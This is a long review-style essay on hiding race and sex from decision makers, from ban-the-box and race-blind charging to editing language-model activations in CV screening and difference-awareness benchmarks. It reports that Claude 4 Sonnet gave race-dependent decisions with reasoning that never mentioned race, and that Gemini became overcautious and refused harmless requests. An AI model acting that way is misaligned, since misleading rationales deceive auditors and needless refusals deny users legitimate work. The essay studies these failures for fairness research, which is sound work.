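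Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested whether employers do this. They sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. They varied whether each man had a criminal record and whether his name was typical of Black or White Americans. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Study Finds Employer Bias Increased After ‘Ban-the-Box’*, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws and 45% more afterwards.

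It is less certain that the laws reduced employment. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, compared places that adopted the policy at different times. They found that the policy lowered the probability of employment by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected the coding of some of the laws in this analysis. With the corrected coding, the effect on Black and Hispanic men remained in one national survey but not in a larger one. Agan and Starr's experiment is stronger evidence that employers guess who has a criminal record, because the researchers controlled everything on the applications, but it measured only callbacks and not hiring.

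Employers in France could see the weaknesses in a CV but not the background that might explain them. Employers in New Jersey could see an applicant's apparent race but not whether he had a criminal record. In both cases, the missing fact would have helped them interpret the one they had. An orchestra jury has less need to guess because it hears a sample of the work it is hiring for.

### Redacting the police report

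A prosecutor deciding whether to charge a suspect works largely from a police officer's written account. Race can come up anywhere in that account, so hiding it from the prosecutor requires checking the whole text. *Blind Justice* (2021) describes software that Alex Chohlas-Wood, Joe Nudell and colleagues built to do this and introduced at a large US district attorney's office. The software finds explicit mentions of race, and details that suggest it, such as names, hair colour and neighbourhoods, and replaces them with neutral labels. The prosecutor makes a provisional decision from the redacted account before opening the full file.

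The researchers tested the redaction and its effect on charging separately. Human readers found it difficult to guess a suspect's race from the redacted accounts, which kept most of their other content. Charging rates hardly changed. The researchers had found little evidence that prosecutors in this office treated suspects differently by race even before it began using the software, so the software had little bias to correct. Redaction is feasible, but its effect in an office with a real bias is still unknown.

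Redaction also cannot remove a bias that entered the case earlier. If officers arrest Black people on weaker suspicion, or describe the same behaviour as more threatening when the suspect is Black, their account will still be distorted after the racial terms are removed. Like the French employers, a prosecutor who does not know the suspect's race is missing the fact that would put the account in context, and so has less reason to question it.

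California passed a law in 2022 requiring race-blind charging. Since 1 January 2025, prosecutors have had to make the initial decision whether to charge without knowing the race of the suspect, victims or witnesses. Prosecutors then review the complete file and decide the specific charges. If this second review reverses the initial decision, the office must record and explain the change. Offices may exempt some categories of crime, including homicides and hate crimes. In a hate crime, race may be part of what the prosecutor has to prove. Offices must also make data from the process available for research.

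### A blind decider and an informed auditor

The Californian procedure hides race from the prosecutor making the first decision, but the office still has it on file. Teichman and colleagues note that an organisation can hold information that some of its members do not have. Orchestras did this too. The jury gave marks to numbered candidates, and only the personnel manager knew which name belonged to which number.

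This arrangement lets someone check the decisions afterwards. In California, for example, a researcher could examine whether prosecutors who changed their minds after seeing the full file switched towards charging more often when the suspect was Black than when the suspect was White. A difference would not prove bias, since the full file also contains other new evidence, but it would identify decisions to investigate further.

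Nobody could make the comparison without knowing the suspects' race. Suppose an employer interviews 20 of 100 applicants, half of them women. It may have interviewed ten women and ten men, or no women and 20 men, and the total is the same. In general, if women make up a share *s* of applicants, and the interview rates for women and men are *w* and *m*, the overall rate is

*r* = *s* × *w* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

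An auditor who knows only *r* and *s* has one equation with two unknowns, so the auditor cannot calculate the difference between *w* and *m*. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the standard measures of fairness between groups need complete demographic data.

Guessing the attribute only partly helps. If the groups are equal in size and the auditor mislabels a fraction *e* of each at random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With one person in five mislabelled, a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 12. Goldin and Rouse had to infer some musicians' sex from their names. They repeated their analysis with census figures on how often each name belongs to a woman, and got similar results. They had no comparable way to identify race, so they could not study whether the screen helped Black musicians, even though a Black cellist had sued the New York Philharmonic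 in 1968 over auditions held without a screen.

Agan and Starr avoided collecting anyone's race by inventing the applicants and choosing their names. This method works well for testing how employers respond to a name, but it cannot show how real applicants fared, or whether a procedure that already hides names disadvantages one group through something else on the CV.

### Collecting sensitive data to look for bias

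An auditor who needs to know people's race may be forbidden to collect it. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religious belief and certain other characteristics. Sex and age are not on its list, so an employer can check for sex bias more easily than for racial bias. Wang and colleagues give the example of the US consumer finance regulator, which requires lenders to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using their race, religion or sex. Mortgages are an exception. US law makes mortgage lenders ask for and report applicants' race and sex, so outsiders can compare approval rates.

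Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. They may process sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must limit and document access, may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must also record why they needed the data.

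The exception covers the company that develops the software, but an employer that buys it may be the only one to see how it treats real applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader replacement, Article 4a, which would extend the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. It would also weaken the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

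Auditing for discrimination raises a privacy objection because it requires a record of the facts that people fear others will use against them. Someone may steal the record, or the organisation may find another use for it. Wang and colleagues note that some applicants to fields dominated by the other sex withhold their gender because they expect discrimination. To include them, an auditor would have to press them to disclose their gender or infer it without their consent. Leaving them out could distort the result, since people who expect discrimination may be the ones who experience it.

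The AI Act's safeguards address much of this objection. Separating the auditor from the decider addresses more of it, because a recruiter who never sees the data cannot act on it. But an organisation that deletes such data after correcting a biased system may be unable to find and compensate the people the system had already turned away, the way the US transplant network compensated Black kidney patients.

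## Removing race and gender inside a model that screens job applicants

In the French trial and in Californian prosecutors' offices, someone removed information from a document before another person read it. When a language model reads a CV, an engineer can leave the CV unchanged and edit the model's activations instead. Karvonen and Marks compared this approach with anti-bias instructions.

### Four instructions against bias

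The researchers took 111 real CVs from IT workers and varied the names and pronouns, so that the same CV could appear to come from a Black or White, male or female candidate. Each model answered yes or no to whether the employer should interview the candidate. Since nothing else differed, a consistent gap in interview rates had to come from the name and pronouns. The researchers tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models, whose weights anyone can download. All of these models are now more than a year old.

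Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest gave several paragraphs of fair-hiring principles. When the prompts otherwise contained only a CV and a job description, the racial gap averaged over the four instructions was below 2 percentage points in every model, although GPT-4o still favoured women by nearly 4 points.

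Then Karvonen and Marks added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, the gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to almost 12. No instruction was reliably better than the others. With the legal warning, Mistral's gap was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the other three instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 11 points with the same warning.

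The cause of the preference for Black and female candidates remains unexplained. The researchers deleted the most obvious possible cause, the language about diversity on Meta's page, and the gaps stayed about as large. They also found bias in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering shrank the racial gaps to between 0 and 4 points. The gaps widened again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the prompt limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either in the reasoning. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams", reasoning that her government IT experience would transfer to a private company, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, citing his government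 experience as one reason. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so an auditor would have to see both to suspect bias.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

The alternative they tested, affine concept editing, uses the following procedure for sex at each layer, and the same procedure for race.

1. Run the model on invented scenarios that describe a man in one version and a woman in the other. Average the activations for each group, giving *r*₁ for women and *r*₂ for men.
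2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, then scale the whole to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Find where the two averages fall along that direction and take the midpoint: *b* = ½(*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*).
4. When the model reads a CV, replace every activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the women's average along *u* is 1.6 and the men's is 0.4, so *b* is 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose this one has only two, *v* = (1.0, 1.5), and *u* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *v*·*u* = 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, which is on the women's side. The edit subtracts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.52, 0.86), whose position along *u* is exactly 1. A man's CV that starts at 0.3 moves up by 0.7 and also ends at 1. The edit leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged, and the engineer hopes the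 candidate's experience and skills are represented there.

The formula from *Amnesic Probing* would move everyone to 0 instead. In the example, 0 is below both groups' averages, so the later layers would get values they rarely receive in normal use. Karvonen and Marks found that moving activations to 0 worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give a valid answer.

### Equal interview rates, at a different level

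The method needs access to a model's activations, so only the open models could be edited. An employer who rents a commercial model through the developer's website cannot use the method. The table shows interview rates with the Meta description, averaged over the four instructions, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | White candidates, before → after | Black candidates, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
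|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% → 79.5% | 80.7% → 79.1% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% → 86.5% | 85.1% → 86.9% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% | 79.9% → 79.8% |

The edit reduced the racial gap to below 1 point in all four models. The average gap for race or sex stayed under 2.5 points in every setting that Karvonen and Marks tried. These averages make the edit look slightly more effective than it was, because small gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Mistral favoured White candidates by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 under another, and Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one of the four instructions. Still, editing worked far better than any of the instructions.

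Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where White candidates' chances hardly changed and Black candidates lost their advantage, but it doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B. If the edit had only removed a preference, both groups should have ended up between the old rates of 48% and 59%, but both ended up at 67%, so the edit made this model more lenient towards everyone. Given the General Motors description and told to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the same model recommended 59% of them before the edit and 74% after. MMLU would not reveal this kind of damage, and nobody knows whether the edited models pick better or worse engineers, because the CVs come with no record of the candidates' job performance.

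The strongest evidence that the edit acts on race itself comes from the anonymous CVs that listed a college's alumni group. On these, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, both models instead favoured candidates from mostly White colleges, by about 2 points or less. The researchers had found the direction *u* using names and explicit descriptions in invented scenarios. Since the edit also worked on colleges, the models very likely represent race in a similar way whether the clue is a college or a name or description.

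### When no linear classifier can find an attribute

The edit builds on several years of work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text or an image. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold, to predict a protected attribute. They removed the direction the classifier used, then repeated the process with new classifiers until they could no longer predict the attribute. One round is usually not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information, but every round also removes other information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that removing only the direction of the difference between the groups' averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35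 rounds of the earlier method, and disturbed the relations between other words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at an applicant's group exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

Equal averages are enough because a linear score, *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *c*, has an average over women of *w*·(women's average embedding) + *c*, and likewise for men. If the two average embeddings are the same, so are the two average scores. The usual penalties for wrong predictions are convex, so replacing every score with that shared average never increases the average penalty within either group. The classifier therefore can't do better than giving everyone the same score, which is only guessing. Conversely, suppose the average embeddings differ, and *d* is the women's average minus the men's.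 Adding a very small positive multiple of *d*·*x* to the best constant guess raises women's scores slightly relative to men's, on average, and improves the predictions.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, removes whatever correlates with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (18 categories such as noun and verb) from a small language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than chance.

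By this standard, Karvonen and Marks's edit does not fully erase race or sex, even from the data used to fit it. The edit divides each number in the difference between the averages by how much that number usually varies, then removes the resulting direction from activations that have not been scaled in this way. If the averages differ by (1, 1) and the second number varies twice as much as the first, the edit removes the direction (1, 0.5), scaled to length 1. A difference of (−0.2, 0.4) remains, and a linear classifier could use it. The small gaps in interview rates suggest that the model's decisions mostly don't depend on this remainder, so it may not matter to applicants. Because a difference remains, the evidence for this edit is the interview rates rather than the theorem.

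### Traces that remain

Even when the theorem's condition holds, a nonlinear rule can sometimes recover gender. Suppose that along some direction half of the women are at −1 and half at +1, while all of the men are at 0. Both averages are 0, so no linear classifier can beat guessing, but labeling everyone far from 0 as a woman and everyone else as a man identifies everyone correctly. Language models contain many nonlinear steps and could learn such a rule.

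In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much information remains after erasure in practice. They applied LEACE to four vision models' embeddings of celebrity faces, then tried to recover visible attributes. They scored each attempt by the probability that a face with the attribute ranks above a face without it. A linear probe scored exactly 0.50, no better than guessing, on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90. An auditor who ran only the linear probe would have missed that most of the information was still available.

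They also prove that removing an attribute from a whole population conflicts with removing it among people who are alike in what matters for the task. For example, a linear score might average 1 for qualified engineers and 0 for unqualified ones, whatever their sex, in a pool where 40% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. The men's average is then 0.4 and the women's 0.2, so the score is correlated with sex. LEACE has to make these averages equal. It could add 0.2 to every woman's score, but then qualified women would score higher on average than qualified men, and a classifier could use that difference to tell them apart. Any other change that still separates qualified from unqualified people has the same problem. The conflict disappears only if the two sexes are equally likely to be qualified.

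He and colleagues found a large effect in hospital X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already been treated. About 88% of images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's diagnostic score from 0.91 to 0.73, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in treated patients than in untreated ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, other classifiers could still identify those with a tube, with a score of 0.77. A variant that removed only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis hid the tube about as well and kept the diagnostic score at 0.87.

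The same conflict probably explains a result from Belrose and colleagues, who used data similar to hiring data. They erased gender from embeddings of short biographies and had a classifier predict each person's occupation. The classifier correctly identified members of an occupation at different rates for women and men. Erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. Occupation and gender are associated, so linear traces of gender could survive within each occupation, and retraining may have let the classifier use them. An employer who erases gender and then tunes the screening model on past hiring decisions could undo much of the benefit in the same way.

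Karvonen and Marks avoid part of this conflict because they find the direction by comparing scenarios that are identical apart from the person described. The difference between the averages therefore contains little information about qualifications. If they had compared the real CVs of male and female engineers, the direction would have captured any differences in experience as well as sex, and the edit would have removed both.

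Several research teams have also tried to block nonlinear recovery. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection that makes the demographic groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. In the example above, this would mean removing the direction in which women are at −1 and +1. Removing more directions hides the attribute better but loses more of the other information, and they call nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, compare what different methods guarantee. An extension of LEACE blocks quadratic classifiers, so it would also work in that example, and other methods block particular families of curves. Their own method is guaranteed to block every kind of classifier, but only if group membership shifts the embeddings in a simple way that real data may not follow. Belrose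 and colleagues conjecture that no method can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data were generated, because the attribute could be present in something like encrypted form.

### CVs that reveal gender through neutral words

Language models now write CVs as well as read them, and their wording can reveal an applicant's gender even after names are removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 male and female, German and Turkish names, and had several models write a CV for each combination. They deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared could still identify whether the model had received a man's or a woman's name for 83% of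 CVs by ChatGPT, 88% by Gemini and 67% by a smaller open model, compared with 50% for guessing. It could hardly distinguish CVs written for German names from those written for Turkish names.

The most reliable clue to an applicant's gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist. All three models used it more for women. For men, ChatGPT preferred the gendered word *Fachmann*, and Gemini preferred *Profi*. The cleaning step merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form, *Fachfrau*, but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the choice between them still indicated gender. A longer list of synonyms would fix this case, but not other word pairs that nobody anticipated. Applicants can more easily avoid the problem by leaving their name out of the prompt.

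Leininger and colleagues did not test whether such clues bias a screening model. If they do, whether an edit inside the model would help depends on how the bias works. If the model infers from *Fachkraft* that the candidate is a woman and then treats her differently, moving the sex signal to its midpoint should help, as it did with the colleges. If the model simply rates a *Profi* above a *Fachkraft*, it disadvantages women without using its representation of sex, so the edit would not help.

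### Erasing an attribute without labels for it

All of these erasers need examples labelled by race or sex, which employers often lack. Karvonen and Marks used invented people instead. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used what real people wrote about themselves. Its models predicted whether readers of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, would rate an answer as helpful. The researchers found the 50 directions in which the representations of the answers varied most closely with those of the writers' "About Me" texts, and removed them.

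On the programming site, the disparity between users from different countries fell from 11.5 points to 2.0, better than the 3.4 achieved with country labels, while accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. The gender disparity fell less, from 11.6 to 10.4 points on one site and from 9.9 to 9.5 on another. On the programming site, where there had been almost none, it rose from 0.3 to 1.5. People may reveal more about where they live or work than about their gender when they describe themselves. Shao and colleagues could discover that the results were worse for gender only because they had inferred gender from users' names for the evaluation.

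### Whether an edited model can recognise discrimination

Removing a concept harms a model's performance more when the model needs that concept for many other tasks. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions made no difference. A model needs grammar for almost every sentence, but few MMLU questions require it to distinguish women from men, so the small losses in three of the four edited models are little evidence of how the edit would affect tasks that depend on that distinction.

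An employer might want the same model to check job adverts before publication. If the edit worked perfectly, the model would process "waitress" and "waiter" alike, and might miss that an advert for a waitress excludes men. It might still flag "men only", because the phrase limits the job to one sex, but it could misidentify the excluded group. It could also summarise poorly a complaint that a manager asks only women about their plans for children. Monitoring would be harder, because a probe that reads the direction *u* would return the midpoint for every candidate.

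None of the erasure studies above tested these predictions. Karvonen and Marks measured interview rates and MMLU scores, and they say their edit may leave much of the model's understanding of race and gender in place. An easy direct test would be to give the edited and unedited models pairs of adverts, one lawful and one discriminatory, and compare how often each model identifies the unlawful one.

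The employer may be able to avoid this loss. Because the edit changes the model's activations and not its weights, a program can switch it on when the model reads a CV and off when it reviews an advert or a complaint. The employer could also use the unedited model to audit the edited model's decisions, provided it has kept the applicants' names.

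## Language models that overlook race where it matters

Training meant to make a model fair can unintentionally make it less likely to register race. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found this in Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of open models. They compared the models before and after alignment, the post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. Alignment nearly eliminated one kind of racial bias but made another much stronger.

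### Matching "black" with "revolver"

The experiment adapts a psychological test of how readily people link social groups with good and bad words. In an implicit prompt, the model is given two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and must write "black" or "white" after each, using each once. In the matching explicit prompt, it must say whether it agrees that black is more related to revolver and white to wallet. Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts about weapons, guilt and unpleasant adjectives, keeping each pair as similar as they could in length, wording and word order. An unbiased model would reject almost all of the explicit statements and, on the implicit prompts, match "black" with the bad word half the time.

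In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

The aligned model seems to have treated "black" as a colour unless the prompt was plainly about people, which may explain its implicit bias. When the prompt included an instruction to consider black and white purely as colours, implicit bias hardly changed, at 93.6%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words, it fell to 38.5%, a slight tilt in favour of the Black names.

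This makes the 91.4% less alarming than it looks. A model sorting colours may be reproducing the old association of black with death and gloom rather than a stereotype about Black people. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for a chatbot, since a user who reads "black: guilty" cannot tell which meaning produced it. But names are a more direct test of how the model would treat a Black person, and with names the bias against Black people disappeared.

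### Restoring the racial meaning

Sun and colleagues tested how the smaller 8B version represented "black" and "white". They asked it whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's activations with those for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt. They subtracted the rise in the probability of "race" from the rise in the probability of "color", so a positive score means that the activations represented colour more than race. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as with a prompt that explicitly identified the words as colours (0.189). It scored −0.345 with people's names, so it still had the concept of race and applied it to them. Before alignment, the model scored −0.022 for the ambiguous words, close to an even balance between race and colour.

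Next they tested whether the missing racial meaning caused the bias. They recorded the aligned 8B model's activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", then substituted them into the model as it answered implicit prompts. Bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Substitution worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

Fine-tuning the 8B model on 431 examples that gave ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" a racial meaning reduced implicit bias further, to 42.4%. This result is harder to interpret because the examples taught more than the meaning of two words. One of them says that Black and White employees experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias, so the model may have learned to bring up discrimination whenever it saw the words. When the training changed all of the layers, the model also failed to give a clear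 answer to about 17% of the questions in a check on explicit bias, up from 0.7% before.

Sun and colleagues conclude that an aligned model's safeguards against racial bias work only when the model represents race. The substitution test supports this only for the 8B model, whose safeguards were weak. After alignment, that model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Sun and colleagues also had the 70B model describe its own activations for the two words, and alignment seemed to have made racial interpretations rarer in that model too. But they did not test whether restoring those interpretations would reduce its bias.

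Other research has found similar patterns. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites an earlier study in which explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as models grew larger. But Llama may be an especially bad case. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which hints at a person's group through typical characteristics, found that Llama-3.3-70B had the most implicit bias of the open models and that commercial models made less stereotyped associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers significantly reduced implicit bias in some model families but not in others.

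### Questions on which the groups differ

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. Writing for Google, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players, but had failed to allow for requests that "should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Gemini needed the concept of ethnicity to vary the soldiers, but it varied ethnicity where it should have followed the historical record.

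Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use Gemini's images of soldiers to introduce a more general lack of what they call difference awareness, the ability to recognise when a difference between social groups is relevant to the right answer. For example, a model needs this ability to recognise that the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups the same, so a model that ignored race and sex could pass them.

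Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are descriptive, so the answers depend on facts. One question concerns a clothing store that bans staff from wearing anything on their heads. The store may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. The other four are normative, so the answers depend on values. One question asks whether a white American or a member of the Lakota tribe should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize.

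In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 call for treating them alike. Let *A* be the number of questions of the first kind on which the model picks the right group, and *W* the number of questions of the second kind on which it wrongly picks either group. The two metrics are

DiffAware = *A* / 1,000

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *W*)

If a model picks the right group 600 times and wrongly picks a group 200 times, its DiffAware is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always answers "both the same" gets half the questions right but has a DiffAware of 0. A model that always picks the disadvantaged group can reach a DiffAware of 1, but its CtxtAware is then 1,000/2,000, or 0.5.

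Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored nearly perfectly on two popular older benchmarks, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new one. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

The researchers gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts from earlier work, including "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". DiffAware fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts saying that fairness can require treating groups differently raised DiffAware on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware. Both kinds of prompt changed how often the models distinguished between groups but did not make them better at telling when they should.

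In the five models that Wang and colleagues could also test before post-training, the post-trained version did better on both metrics, so post-training as a whole did not cause the problem. This result is evidence against a general claim that alignment makes models blind to groups, but it does not contradict the findings of Sun and colleagues, who studied ambiguous words.

### Disregarding the person along with the description

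Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found that an instruction to ignore race can have a stranger effect on recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In their game, somebody draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour. The model has to estimate how reliable the report is and then work out which urn the chip came from. An estimate of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because it is as likely to be false as true. Only the description of the person reporting the colour varies.

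OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, gave exactly 0.5 to 46% of the people described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it gave any other estimate, it trusted the Black people slightly more, at 0.85 on average against 0.81. The overall averages are

Black: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69

White: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

An auditor who left out the cases where the model declined to judge would conclude that it favoured Black people.

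By contrast, Claude Opus 5 never declined to judge, and a larger OpenAI model declined slightly more often for white people. Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant backfired, and it declined to judge between 63% and 93% of the people in every group, including those with no description. Feedback worked better than this instruction. Arnold and colleagues scored the model's estimates over twelve rounds and showed it after each round whether the report had been true, and the gap between Black and white people shrank to below 0.02 in four of the five set-ups they tried.

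### Asking whether the groups differ before asking for an answer

A model with a low DiffAware score may lack knowledge of a difference, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. Working out whether a difference matters and what follows from it is hard, and they suggest that models fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same.

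Their remedy is to have the model decide whether group membership is relevant to a question before answering it. The model first reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. One gives everyone equal basic liberties, and the other allows inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. The model then answers "liberty" if the groups should be treated alike, or "difference" if group membership is relevant.

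Zhang and colleagues tried the two-stage method on ten models and the four normative sets, and compared it with four other kinds of prompt, one of which included worked examples from the benchmark. The two-stage method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set. It came first for all ten models on questions about affirmative action, which ask whether there should be extra efforts to bring a group into an occupation.

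But DiffAware leaves out the questions that call for equal treatment, and the method often made the models' answers to those questions worse. The table gives the number of right answers per 1,000 affirmative-action questions of each kind for two of the models, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and method | Groups should be distinguished | Groups should be treated alike | Right overall |
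|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, asked directly | 118 | 985 | 55% |
| GLM-5.1, two stages | 791 | about 630 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, asked directly | 768 | about 440 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, two stages | 897 | 140 | 52% |

GLM-5.1's results support the theory well. When asked directly, it almost always answered that neither group needed extra help. When asked in two stages, it found most of the cases where the benchmark calls for help and got more questions right overall. Luna, by contrast, just singled out a group more often. Its CtxtAware score was 897/(897 + 860), or 0.51, about what a model would score by always choosing the underrepresented group.

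The first stage was mostly responsible. Eight of the ten models labelled more than 96% of the affirmative-action questions "difference", although half the questions should have been labelled "liberty". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method moves the shortcut from the second stage to the first. When they replaced the models' labels with correct or wrong ones, the answers on the two sets about stereotypes changed little, so the models were not relying much on the labels there. On the affirmative-action set, Luna answered 86% of the questions correctly with correct labels and 27% with wrong ones. But a correct label almost determines whether "neither group" is the right answer, so this result mainly shows that Luna can use the label as a clue.

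Better evidence for the theory comes from inside the models. The researchers changed only the label on each question and noted which neurons (the individual units of a layer) responded most. Switching off the 100 neurons in each layer most associated with "difference" lowered DiffAware by 14 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for random neurons. When the models answered without a label, activity in six of the seven that the researchers could examine was weighted towards the equal-treatment neurons on more than 70% of the questions.

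### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

The remedy depends on whether the model lacks a relevant fact or has it and does not use it. If a model lacks information about which occupations employ few women, a developer has to supply it, either by further training or by having the model look it up. Splitting the question into stages will not help. If the model has the information but does not use it, a simple change to the prompt might help, while adding more facts will not. A developer can still try this when a model ignores a relevant difference, but not after the concept has been erased, because no prompt will restore it.

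Training can also directly teach a model to recognise relevant differences. *DART* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Llama model on a stronger model's answers, which raised the small model's accuracy at this task from 39.0% to 68.8%. The model's explanations became more harmful as its accuracy improved, so the researchers repaired them with another round of training.

### Whose values the benchmark contains

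Many people would reject some of the "right" answers in the normative sets. One question is whether more effort should go into increasing the number of management analysts from any group, and the benchmark's answer is Black Americans. A model that answers "no additional effort is needed for either group" loses the point, even if it can state exactly how few Black management analysts there are. Its answer may reflect the principle that employers should ignore race, which many people hold and which has recently gained ground in US courts. The score doesn't distinguish a model that fails to detect a difference between groups from one that detects it but answers on a different principle.

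Wang and colleagues state the value behind each normative set, invite users to leave out sets they disagree with, and advise against averaging the scores. They also cite research linking prejudice to the belief that affirmative action is unnecessary. That is a weak defence of the answer, because a view can be more common among prejudiced people and still be right.

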